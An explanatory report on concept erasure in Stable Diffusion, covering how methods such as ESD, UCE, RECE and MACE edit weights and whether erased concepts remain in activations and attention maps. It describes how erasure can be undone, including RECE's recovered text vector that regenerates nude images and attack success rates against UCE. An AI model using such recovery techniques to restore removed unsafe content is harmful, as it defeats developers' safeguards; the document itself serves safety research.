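# What erased diffusion models still represent: residual concepts in activations and attention maps

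## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image, and what concept erasure changes

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops drawing a chosen concept, such as an object, a painter's style or nudity. The aim is to let a developer publish the model's weights without the unwanted ability. A filter on the output images does not achieve this, since anyone with the code can delete it. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of compute and removes the ability only partly. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) cite 150,000 GPU-hours for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images. On 4,703 test prompts, they still found exposed body parts in 417 of its images, compared with 796 for the older version 1.4.

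Concept erasure works on a model that has already been trained. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes it from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Nobody has a list of the pictures from which a model learned to draw cats, so an erasure method targets the concept of a cat directly.

The running example is cats. "Cat" is the target concept, which the edit is meant to remove, and "dog" is the anchor concept, to which the edit redirects the target's text. The original model is the network before the edit, and the erased model is the network after it. Given "a photo of a cat", the erased model draws a dog, or at least an image without a cat. This report is about the residual representation, which is the information about cats that remains in the network as it generates that image.

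Nearly all the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model that researchers keep using because it takes little compute to run. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses it for its main experiments for that reason, and includes only a preliminary study on FLUX, a newer model built as a Transformer. Findings about the inner blocks of version 1.4 may not apply to Transformer models like FLUX.

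### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoising network called the U-Net, and an image decoder. Its general design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (roughly, words) and returns a vector of 768 numbers for each. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the encoder is a pretrained CLIP network whose weights stay fixed, and the U-Net receives the whole sequence of vectors rather than a single summary. When used as input to the U-Net, these vectors are called the text conditioning.

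The encoder also mixes information between tokens. In "a cat on a sofa", the vector for "sofa" contains some information about the cat, and so does the vector for the marker that closes every prompt. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the closing marker's vector, and the original model still drew a puppy. An edit that changes only the vector for "cat" therefore leaves some information about the cat in the other vectors.

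The picture itself starts as noise. To save computation, the model works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. A separately trained autoencoder turns a 512×512 colour image into a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each position, 48 times fewer numbers in all. During training, the developers added random noise ε to such latents and trained the U-Net to predict that noise from the noisy latent z_t, the timestep t and the text conditioning c. The loss is the squared error, averaged over images, noise samples and timesteps:

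L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the U-Net with weights θ. Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts with a latent of pure noise, then repeats a loop, typically for about 50 steps, in which the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent and the sampler removes some of it. Coarse structure forms before detail. Lu and colleagues write in the MACE paper that the early steps of a portrait give a vague outline that could be anybody, and the identity emerges later. The early outline of a sitting cat would presumably fit many other animals too.

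With the prompt as its only guide, this loop follows the text rather loosely. Stable Diffusion therefore makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the technique. In the form that the erasure literature mostly uses, the guided prediction is

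ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

where ∅ stands for the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write it as 1 + w times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, which is the same formula with s = 1 + w.) One network can make both predictions because its training dropped the text from a share of the examples, 10% for version 1.4. The sample code from CompVis sets s to 7.5.

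If the edit makes the prediction for "cat" equal to the prediction for the empty prompt, the bracket in that formula is zero, and the image comes out as if the prompt were empty, whatever the scale. If the prediction for "cat" equals the one for "dog" instead, guidance pushes the image towards a dog. Guidance multiplies any small remnant of the cat in the conditional prediction by 7.5 at every step, so a difference that looks negligible in one pass through the network can still affect the final image if it points towards something catlike.

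After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

### Inside the U-Net

An activation is the output of a layer for one input. In the U-Net, it is a vector of numbers at each position of a grid. Weights are fixed after training or editing, while activations are recomputed for each prompt, noise sample and denoising step. Erasure changes the weights, and most studies that look for traces of the erased concept examine activations.

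The U-Net's down blocks shrink the grid from 64×64 to 32×32, 16×16 and then 8×8. A middle block, also called the bottleneck, works at 8×8, and up blocks then bring the grid back to 64×64. *SD-Acc* (2025) describes skip connections that carry the output of each down block to the matching up block, which takes it in along with the output of the preceding block. Information can therefore bypass the middle block, so a researcher who finds no trace of a cat there hasn't ruled out that the skip connections carry one.

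Most blocks repeat the same sequence of a convolutional layer, then self-attention, in which image positions exchange information, then cross-attention, which brings in the text. *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (2023) describes this sequence for version 1.5, which is nearly identical to version 1.4. Version 1.4 has sixteen cross-attention layers. *P+* (2023), a paper on feeding different text to different layers, counts six on the way down, one in the middle and nine on the way up.

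Each of the sixteen does the same calculation with its own weights. It forms queries Q from the image features φ(z_t) that reach it, and keys K and values V from the text conditioning:

Q = W_Q φ(z_t), K = W_K c, V = W_V c

map = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = map × V

For the prompt "a photo of a cat", the layer multiplies the features at each position on the 16×16 grid by W_Q to get a query, and each token's vector by W_K to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is that token's score at that position. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, to keep them in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum on. The weights for "cat" at all 256 positions, laid out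 as a picture, form the cross-attention map for "cat", which is brightest where the word has most influence.

Within a layer, the keys help determine where a word acts, and the values determine what it contributes there. An edit to W_V alone could therefore leave a layer's attention map for "cat" over the animal's body while the vectors delivered to those positions are dog vectors. Conversely, a faint map for "cat" does not eliminate the word's influence, because the attention weights at each position must sum to one, and the remaining weight goes to other tokens, some of which carry a little information about "cat".

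The prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention, but other layers also help form the objects in the image. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of a car, generated from different prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention helped form the car in both images. An edit can therefore stop the prompt from invoking a concept while leaving those other layers unchanged, which is why it matters so much which weights a method changes.

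### What each erasure method edits

Eight erasure methods recur in studies of residual representations. Nearly all date from 2023 and 2024, early in the field's history. They are worth knowing mainly because they are the ones whose effects inside the model researchers have examined.

The two oldest come from the same paper, under the name Erased Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tune the U-Net for 1,000 steps so that its prediction for "cat" moves away from the one that the original model would make. ESD-x updates only the cross-attention layers, so its effect is tied to the word. ESD-u updates the rest of the U-Net and leaves cross-attention alone. Its inventors recommend it for content such as nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt does not mention it. (Some later papers describe ESD-u as tuning cross-attention, which is the reverse of the original definition.)

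Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute new key and value matrices directly from a formula, in under a minute. The formula makes the vector for "cat" produce, as nearly as possible, the keys and values that "dog" produced in the original model:

W_new c_cat ≈ W_old c_dog

UCE can also keep the outputs for a list of other concepts unchanged. The rest of the network stays the same, so UCE works almost purely by redirection.

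RECE, introduced by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, starts from a UCE edit and solves for the text vector that would make the edited matrices produce the old "cat" keys and values again. It then redirects that vector as well, and can repeat the cycle. The whole procedure takes about three seconds and still changes only the key and value matrices.

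MACE edits the same matrices. It first adjusts them so that the other words in a cat prompt behave as they would if the prompt had named something more general. Then it trains a small add-on to the matrices, called a LoRA module, which lowers the values of the cross-attention map for "cat" in the region where the cat would be. Finally, it merges the add-ons for as many as 100 concepts into one model.

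The remaining three are more aggressive. Gradient ascent is training in reverse: the updates make images of cats less likely under the model instead of more likely. The task-vector method of Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, takes a detour to a similar end. They first fine-tune the U-Net to produce cats, record how far the weights moved, and then move the original weights the opposite way:

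θ_erased = θ − α (θ_cat − θ)

The number α sets the strength of the edit, which must be high enough to remove cats but low enough to avoid damaging other concepts. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) first runs an adversarial search for inputs that bring the concept back, then removes the concept in a single round of fine-tuning with the help of an anchor concept.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) divides concept erasure methods into two kinds. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from a concept, such as cats, but may leave its knowledge of that concept in place. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to generate a cat, whatever the prompt. This division is a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, and Lu, Kriplani and colleagues acknowledge that some methods, including MACE and STEREO, look different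 under different tests.

Neither version of ESD changes the text encoder, and neither do UCE, RECE, MACE or the task-vector edits to the U-Net. The encoder therefore produces the same vector for "cat" as it did before erasure, and any change in how the model draws cats comes from later stages.

### Decodable, usable, or supplied by the test

The claim that the cat is still inside the erased model could mean several things, and the literature often conflates them.

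It could mean that the target is decodable. To test this, a researcher can run the erased model on many prompts about cats and many about dogs, record the activations of, for example, the middle block, and train a separate classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes cat prompts from dog prompts. But the text encoder still produces different vectors for the two words, and unless the edit cancels that difference completely, some of it will pass through the network. Even if the edit perfectly redirects the vector at "cat", the vector at the closing marker still carries information about the word. A nonsense word might well be distinguishable from "dog" in the same way. So the classifier can succeed by detecting which prompt was used, even if the activations contain nothing about what a cat looks like.

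A stronger claim is that the information is usable, meaning that it changes the image the model makes. Testing this requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters an activation or an input, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the image shows a cat. Information that a classifier can decode may have no effect on the image if no later layer uses it. A classifier trained on the middle block can also miss information that reaches the image through a skip connection.

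If an erased model still produces a cat, the information needed to draw it may have remained in the weights or come from the test itself. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues use several tests that give the model a lot of information about the concept. In inpainting, the erased model fills in the masked part of a photograph of the concept. In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. Textual inversion supplies information less visibly, by using pictures of the concept to search for a new text vector that makes the erased model reproduce them. Some studies copy an activation from the original model into the erased one, which is the most obvious way to supply information.

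Pham and colleagues build this worry into their definition of safety. They suspect that for some models a long enough prompt can always produce the unwanted image, so they look for the simplest input that does so with more than some small probability. On a toy model of handwritten digits, whose "prompt" is eight numbers, they can search a grid of L values for each number, L⁸ combinations in all, and raise L step by step. They call the calculation impractical for a model the size of Stable Diffusion. The principle is still sound for interpreting the evidence. The less help a test gives the model, the more of the resulting cat must have come from the weights.

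The ideal control would be a second Stable Diffusion model, trained from the start without any images of cats and then given the same masked photograph or partly denoised latent as the erased model. It might still produce a fairly good cat, because it would have been trained on dogs, foxes and fur, and the photograph or latent would provide much of the rest. Only the erased model's improvement over this control could safely count as stored knowledge of cats.

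## How erasure redirects the target's text conditioning to another concept

A common explanation of concept erasure is that it changes what the model draws in response to the word "cat" but not its ability to draw cats. On this redirection account, the edit gives the target's text conditioning the effect that some other text, such as "dog" or an empty prompt, had before, and the rest of the network works as it did. Anyone can check part of this account without generating images, by reading the public training objectives and comparing the weights before and after an edit.

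### What ESD and concept ablation train the model to do

ESD starts from a statement about probabilities. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues want an image x to become less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the target c:

P_θ′(x) ∝ P_θ(x) / P_θ(c|x)^η

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for the edited ones, and η for the strength of the edit. By Bayes' rule, P_θ(c|x) is proportional to P_θ(x|c) / P_θ(x). Taking the logarithm turns the quotients into differences. The gradient of a log probability is, up to a factor that depends on the timestep, the noise that a diffusion model predicts. So the statement about probabilities becomes a goal for the edited model's prediction when the prompt is "cat":

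ε_θ′(z_t, t, c) ← ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) − η · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the concept's contribution, the same difference that guidance multiplies during generation. In each training step, the edited model produces a partly denoised image from the prompt "cat". A frozen copy of the original model makes two predictions for that image, one with the prompt and one without. The update then moves the edited model's prediction towards the combination above.

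With η = 1, the default, this goal lies on the opposite side of the empty-prompt prediction from the original cat prediction. If training met it perfectly and left the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, guidance at scale 7.5 would give the unconditional prediction minus 7.5 times the cat contribution. The sampler would then steer away from cats as strongly as it previously steered towards them. ESD doesn't specify what to steer towards instead, so it has no anchor concept in the strict sense, and "redirection" describes it only loosely.

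Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do choose a destination. In their main example, the target is Grumpy Cat, an animal that became famous online for its sour face, and the anchor is an ordinary cat. They want the edited model's images for "Grumpy Cat" to follow the same distribution as the original model's images for "cat", and they measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole chain of denoising steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian centred on a value computed from the model's prediction. For two Gaussians of equal variance, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so the task reduces to matching noise predictions:

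minimise E w_t ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_anchor) − ε_θ′(z_t, t, c_target)‖²

where w_t is a weight for each timestep. To save memory, they take the anchor's prediction from the model in training, with gradients blocked, instead of keeping a second network. They also add the ordinary diffusion loss on anchor images, because the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and training might otherwise damage the anchor. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

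The latents in this objective come from pictures of the anchor. Kumari and colleagues generate 1,000 images of ordinary cats from 200 prompts, add noise to them, and train on the result. The edited model learns what to predict for "Grumpy Cat" when the partly denoised picture shows an ordinary cat, but no term in the loss covers a partly denoised picture of Grumpy Cat. They also tried training on target images, which worked marginally better for styles and worse for particular objects and characters. ESD takes its latents from the edited model, which presumably generates fewer cats as training proceeds. Neither procedure trains the model much on convincing, partly denoised pictures of the target, so good behaviour on prompts is weak evidence about how an erased model would continue such a picture.

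Both objectives constrain only the final output of the U-Net, so an edit could satisfy them by changing how the text enters the network, by changing the last few layers, or by changing every layer a little. Which of these happens depends on which weights the developer trains. Kumari and colleagues compared training the text embedding of the name, the key and value matrices, and the whole U-Net. Changing only the embedding removed Grumpy Cat about as well as changing the key and value matrices, or better, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring the cat back. Key and value edits were less vulnerable to this.

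After an edit that removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. If erasure works by redirection, failures like this should occur, because an edit tied to one phrase is unlikely to affect a distant phrase that leads to the same picture.

### Redirection as a least-squares problem

UCE imposes the redirection directly, at the point where text enters the U-Net. It takes a set E of targets c_i, each with an anchor c_i*, and a set P of other concepts c_j to preserve. For each key or value matrix W_old, it finds the matrix W that minimises

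Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + λ₁ Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W_old‖²

The terms pull each target towards its anchor's old output, hold the preserved concepts in place, and penalise any change to the matrix. This is the form in which Gong and colleagues use UCE, with both λ₁ and λ₂ set to 0.1. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution in one line:

W = W_old (Σ_E c_i* c_iᵀ + λ₁ Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ + λ₂ I) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + λ₁ Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ + λ₂ I)⁻¹

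I is the identity matrix. The penalty on changes, known as a ridge term, also guarantees that the last bracket has an inverse, so the formula always returns an answer (*Empty SPACE*, 2026).

In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues redirect an artist's name to "art" and redirect "nudity" to the empty prompt. When a name has several tokens, they align its last token with the last token of the replacement. Erasing 100 artists from one model lowered its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, only from 31.32 to 30.08. Erasing 500 artists lowered the score to 21.06, and image quality collapsed.

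With a single target and nothing to preserve, the solution simplifies to

W = W_old + W_old (c* − c) cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ)

Multiplying this by any text vector x shows how the edit changes the outputs for other words. The output for x moves in the direction from the cat's old output to the dog's, by an amount proportional to the dot product of x with the cat's vector. "Kitten" probably overlaps heavily with "cat", so its output moves most of the way. The output for the closing marker of a cat prompt moves only in proportion to the marker's own overlap with "cat". Adding concepts to the preservation list changes these amounts, but the output for a word on neither list still moves according to its overlap with the listed words.

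*TRACE* (2025) states the ideal case as a theorem. If the keys and values of the target ("cat") equal those of the substitute ("dog") in every cross-attention layer and at every denoising step, the edited model treats any prompt containing "cat" as the original model would treat the same prompt with "dog" instead. The proof covers the keys and values of the word itself. In Stable Diffusion, the vectors of later tokens also depend on whether the prompt has "cat" or "dog", so the conclusion holds only if the edit makes those match too.

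### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example shows that such an edit doesn't delete anything. Text vectors have two entries, the old matrix is the identity, "cat" is (1, 0), and "dog" is (0, 1). There are no concepts to preserve, and the ridge term is 0.1.

In the closed-form solution, the left bracket has rows (0.1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the right bracket has rows (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Multiplying the left by the inverse of the right gives a new matrix with rows (0.09, 0) and (0.91, 1), rounded to two decimals. The new matrix leaves "dog" at (0, 1) and maps "cat" to about (0.09, 0.91), which is very close to the output for "dog", so the edit has worked as measured by the output for "cat".

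The determinant of the new matrix is 0.09 × 1 − 0 × 0.91 = 0.09, so the matrix shrinks areas to about an eleventh of their size. Because the determinant isn't zero, the matrix has an inverse and can still produce every output that the old matrix could. With a determinant of zero, it would flatten the plane onto a line, and no input could produce some of the old outputs. The input that now produces the cat's old output (1, 0) is (11, −10), or eleven cats minus ten dogs.

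The edit comes closest to destroying information when the vectors are orthogonal, as in this example. For one target, the edit multiplies volumes by (λ + c·c*) / (λ + ‖c‖²). If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" overlap at all, as those of related words surely do, the dot product c·c* keeps this factor away from zero even when the ridge term λ is tiny. The factor is zero only if c·c* equals −λ.

The toy example is simpler than a real model, where text vectors have 768 entries, a prompt has many of them, and the key and value matrices are not square, so W_old has no inverse. The argument still holds, because in the closed-form solution W_old stands on the left and the two brackets contain only text vectors. Their product, M, is the same for all 32 key and value matrices, because they all receive the same text. In every layer, the edited model computes W_old M c where the original computed W_old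 c, so a UCE-edited model is exactly equivalent to the original model with a linear filter M between the text encoder and the U-Net. The redirection account is therefore literally true for this method. If M has an inverse, feeding the edited model M⁻¹c for each vector c of a prompt produces the original model's image.

This equivalence depends on editing every layer the same way. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a related editor, LocoEdit, that changes only the layers and heads most responsible for a concept. The other layers still receive the cat's original keys and values, unfiltered.

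The toy example also leaves out that some inputs are harder to produce than others. An ordinary prompt probably wouldn't make the text encoder output eleven times the cat vector minus ten times the dog vector. Someone who can only type prompts may never find that vector, but someone with the model's weights can insert it directly.

### Undoing the edit, and repeating it

Gong and colleagues, the inventors of RECE, found such vectors in practice. They started with a UCE model that redirected "nudity" to the empty prompt. Given the word "nudity", it drew landscapes and other unrelated images. They then solved for RECE's vector c′, adding up the errors over all key and value matrices:

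minimise Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖²

This problem also has a closed-form solution. When Gong and colleagues used c′ as the text conditioning, the UCE model generated nude images again. The filter view explains the result, since the best c′ is M⁻¹c, which the filter turns back into the original vector. The experiment confirms that the U-Net can still respond to the old keys and values, but it doesn't show that the word "nudity" still produces them in the edited model, because c′ was computed from the original matrices.

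RECE's next step is to erase c′ too. Erasing it unchanged badly damaged unrelated images, so Gong and colleagues added a penalty on its length. A shorter vector does less harm when erased, and a vector of zeros would do none. In a five-round experiment, only the vectors from the first three rounds still produced nudity. Gong and colleagues stopped at three because further rounds would only have reduced image quality.

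The repetition helps on a standard set of 4,703 prompts, where a detector counted 646 nude body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Attacks that use the model's weights to search for prompts are harder to stop. One of them, UnlearnDiff, succeeded on 80% of its test prompts against UCE and 65% against RECE. This can be expected because each round multiplies the matrices by another invertible filter, and the product of invertible filters is also invertible. Repeated edits presumably push the vectors that produce the old outputs further from ordinary text, but such vectors still exist after any number of rounds.

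A newer method makes the edit invertible by design. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, replace the free choice of a new matrix with a rotation P applied to the old one:

minimise ‖P W C_target − W C_anchor‖² + ‖P W C_keep − W C_keep‖², with PᵀP = I

where each C collects the text vectors of a group of concepts. They chose a rotation after a small experiment on cats. Halving all the keys and values hardly affected the cats that the model drew, while a slight rotation shared by a whole layer turned them into something else. Rotating each column of the matrix separately ruined the images altogether. The experiment covers one concept and a few pictures, but the method built on it can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

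A rotation preserves all distances. If it moves the cat's output to where the dog's used to be, it must also move the dog's output, and the distance between the two stays the same. An external classifier could therefore use the keys and values to distinguish cat prompts from dog prompts as well as before, even if cats no longer appear in the images.

### Which weights change

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct inventory of edited weights. It compares erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the original as part of an audit called SAE-Audit. Besides familiar methods, the comparison includes SPEED, a closed-form editor, and SDErasure, which selects layers according to the kind of concept.

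| Method | What differs from the original U-Net |
|---|---|
| SPEED | 16 value matrices |
| UCE, MACE | 32 key and value matrices |
| ESD-x, SDErasure | 64 cross-attention matrices (query, key, value and output in all 16 layers) |
| ESD-u | 218 modules, none in cross-attention: 64 in self-attention, 80 in residual blocks, 32 in feed-forward layers, 42 elsewhere |

These counts describe the models in that study and would differ in other settings. SDErasure, for instance, can update all attention layers when the target is explicit content. The edits also differ in how much of the U-Net they change. Gong and colleagues calculated that the key and value matrices make up 2.23% of the U-Net, whereas their version of ESD changed 94.65% of it.

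Every method in the table except ESD-u edits only cross-attention, leaving the convolutions and self-attention layers unchanged. This interferes less with other concepts. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with both ESD-x and ESD-u. ESD-x removed it when the prompt named him and barely affected other artists, while ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from other artists' pictures.

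Cross-attention methods edit only the cross-attention matrices, so all other weights stay the same. A convolution that helped draw whiskers in the original model would still do so if it received the same input, but erasure changes that input, so the convolution's activations can be completely different. The edited matrices may also have held some of the model's information about cats, because the value matrices translate words into something the image layers can use.

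The methods also differ in how closely their edits resemble a filter on the text. ESD-x changes query matrices, which act on image features, and output matrices, which act on the mixture of values that attention produces, so a filter on the text alone cannot reproduce its edits in general. MACE changes only key and value matrices, but it trains a separate adjustment for each matrix, and a single filter shared by all layers is unlikely to match them. SPEED changes only value matrices, so a layer given the same image features produces the same attention map for "cat" as before the edit.

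ESD-u is hard to explain as redirection because it leaves the text encoder and the key and value matrices unchanged. The prompt "a photo of a cat" therefore produces the same keys and values as it did before erasure, and the cat is suppressed later in the computation.

Two explanations are compatible with this. The other layers may have learned to detect the incoming cat signal and convert it into something else, which would be redirection at a later stage. Or the edit may have damaged the layers' ability to form a cat at all. ESD-u's effect on artists whom the prompt did not connect with Van Gogh fits the second explanation better, though it could also mean that the layers learned to respond to his style wherever it began to form. Examining the weights alone cannot show which explanation is right. However, Shi and colleagues found that ESD-u was harder to reverse than the cross-attention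 edits when they put missing features back into the activations.

### How the choice of anchor matters

Developers have often chosen anchors by intuition. Kumari and colleagues tried replacing Grumpy Cat with "British Shorthair" and "Felidae" (the cat family) and found that both worked. Bui, Vu and colleagues (*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2025) studied the choice of anchor systematically, using 25 object classes in five groups, such as spaniels and other dogs, heavy vehicles, and musical instruments. They generated 500 images for each class and recorded how often an image classifier's top five guesses included the right class.

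In the first experiments, the anchor was the empty prompt. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, reduced its score to zero. The scores of the other dogs also dropped significantly, while most vehicles, instruments and buildings were barely affected. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells), whose scores fell no matter which concept was erased. The original model drew these two recognisably only about 60% of the time. Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

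Then they erased one concept from each group with seven different anchors:

| Anchor | Removal of the target | Effect on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Least effective | Smallest |
| Close relative, such as another spaniel | Effective | Best preservation among the effective anchors |
| Unrelated concept | Effective | Similar to the empty prompt |
| Empty prompt | Effective | More damage than with a close relative |

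The remaining anchors were a second close relative, a second unrelated concept, and a general term such as "dog". The UCE formula may explain why closeness matters, though it describes only one method. The change to the matrix is proportional to the difference between the anchor's output and the target's. This difference is large for an unrelated anchor but small for a synonym, so an edit using a synonym does little damage but also erases little. A close relative is different enough from the target to change the picture but similar enough to keep the edit small. It probably also preserves more of the target's conditioning, since the keys and values for "cat" should be more similar to those for "dog" than to those for an empty prompt.

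Bui and colleagues automated the choice of anchor. Their method alternates between searching for the anchor that makes the erasure objective hardest to satisfy and training the model to satisfy it. The anchor can be a blend of several concepts.

*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) gives a geometric argument for choosing anchors carefully. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of possible latents. The paper argues that an update based on an empty or badly chosen anchor points almost entirely off this surface, which damages image quality and makes the erasure fragile. It argues that a good anchor is related to the target without being a synonym, and yields an update that runs along the surface.

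The proof depends heavily on the assumption that updates from empty or badly chosen anchors point in effectively random directions. In a space with many more dimensions than the surface, a random direction is bound to point off it, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The practical results are more persuasive. Adding the proposed anchors to existing methods improved concept removal by 6.30% and the quality of other images by 6.65% on average, both measured by CLIP score.

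Nobody can compute the surface directly, so Wen and colleagues adjust the anchor until its cross-attention maps resemble the target's. An edit towards such an anchor would tend to preserve the layout that the target's name used to produce. An attention map in the erased model may therefore look like the target's simply because the developer chose the anchor for that resemblance.

### Identifying the erased concept from the weights

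If an edit mostly redirects one piece of text, the difference between the old and new weights should reveal which text it was, and *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does. Their method, TRACER, takes the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words, and identifies the erased concepts without generating any images.

In the simplified UCE formula, the weight difference is ΔW = W_old (c* − c) cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ). The product ΔWᵀΔW is then a multiple of c cᵀ, and the anchor c* affects only its overall size. Its only important direction is c, the vector for "cat", so comparing that direction with the vectors of all the words in a dictionary would reveal the target.

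Because real edits are messier, TRACER computes ΔWᵀΔW for every changed matrix and combines the results for matrices that receive the same kind of input. For matrices that do not receive text directly, it runs candidate words through the network and records the activations that reach them. It also suppresses directions that many words share, since words aligned with them would score highly after almost any edit. It then picks the word that best explains the difference and repeats this on what is left until no remaining candidate stands out.

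Deng and colleagues counted a TRACER result as correct only if it included every erased object and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was correct 100% of the time for UCE with up to 20 erased concepts and for MACE with up to 10. For ESD, it was correct 100% of the time with one or three concepts and 94% with five. It also scored 100% for two methods on FLUX.

Deng and colleagues also tried to detect erased concepts from images. They generated images with both models for each of 1,000 candidate names and ranked the names by how much the images changed. Even given the number of erased concepts, this method found only 82% of the targets in ESD models with one erased concept and 16% in models with five. Erasure also changes the images of many neighbouring concepts, but the target can be identified much more precisely from the weights.

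TRACER needs a word list that includes the target. It also needs the original weights, so it cannot be used when the base model is private. It assumes that erasure is the only change between the original and erased models. Deng and colleagues tested each erasure method only up to the number of concepts it could erase without breaking down, so their results provide little evidence about heavily damaged models.

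Destroying a model's knowledge of a concept could leave as readable a trace in the weights as redirecting it. To destroy knowledge of cats, for example, an edit would have to change weights that respond to cats. TRACER's success with UCE follows almost directly from the formula. Its success with fine-tuned models shows that their edits are also concentrated on the target, but the direction of a weight change doesn't show whether the edited model can still draw the target.

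## What cross-attention maps show after erasure

Cross-attention maps can help detect redirection inside the network. If an edit gives "cat" the effect of "dog", the map for "cat" should be bright over the dog in the erased model's image. The UCE formula predicts this because the edited key matrix gives "cat" almost the same keys that "dog" had before the edit, so the two words get similar attention scores at each image position. If an edit instead makes the model ignore "cat", the map for that word should be faint.

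### How to extract a map

Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with their own weights. Each head produces a map for each word at every denoising step, so with sixteen layers, eight heads per layer and 50 steps, "cat" has 6,400 maps for a single image. Researchers average these maps, and the result depends on which ones they include.

Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, introduce a method that overwrites one concept with another, and they use maps to check what it did. They take only the five layers that work on the 16×16 grid, two on the way down and three on the way up, and discard the maps for the empty prompt. For each image position p they compute

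M(p) = (1 / 5HT) Σ A_{t,l,h}(p, word)

where A is the weight that position p gives to the word in layer l, head h and step t, H is the number of heads, and T is the number of steps. The result is a single 16×16 picture, in which each cell covers a 32×32 patch of the finished image. Averaging over steps hides some changes. In a 20-step run with the prompt "an image of a truck", the maps for "truck" became sparser as denoising advanced, so the average blends broad early maps with narrow late ones.

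### From gas pump to garbage truck

SPARE trains a small add-on to the network. Given a noisy image and the prompt "gas pump", the edited model learns to predict the noise that the frozen original would predict for the replacement, "garbage truck". A second loss term preserves its predictions for other concepts. Neither term includes the attention maps, so any change in them is a by-product of the training.

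The map for "gas pump" is bright over the pump in the original model and over the garbage truck after fine-tuning. Maps from intermediate checkpoints show attention concentrating on the truck during training. In an experiment comparing replacements, Mola and colleagues also tracked how many images a classifier still labelled as gas pumps. With a truck as the replacement, the share was 100% after 50 training steps, 50% after 150, 6% after 250 and zero from 350 onwards. With a chain saw, it was still 42% after 500 steps.

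Mola and colleagues conclude that the method changes what the word refers to rather than just suppressing it. They point out that the maps already differ at the first denoising step, when the latent is still noise and no truck has formed. This rules out the emerging picture as the cause, but it doesn't show that the keys for "gas pump" have changed, because four cross-attention layers on finer grids come before the first 16×16 one. If the edit changed the values in those layers, the image features reaching the 16×16 layers would differ, and so would the queries and the maps.

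Such maps are also hard to judge by eye. Most generated images have one large object in the middle, so the map for the word naming that object tends to be bright in the centre whatever the object is. Mola and colleagues tried to find the steps at which two concepts diverge by comparing the maps for their prompts, but gave up because this centre bias made the maps too hard to tell apart. Their evidence for substitution is a set of pictures for one pair of concepts. A better test would compare the edited model's map for "gas pump" with the original model's map for "garbage truck", starting from the same noise, over many images. If the edit only redirects "gas pump" to "garbage truck", the two maps should match.

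### Scattered attention when erasure fails

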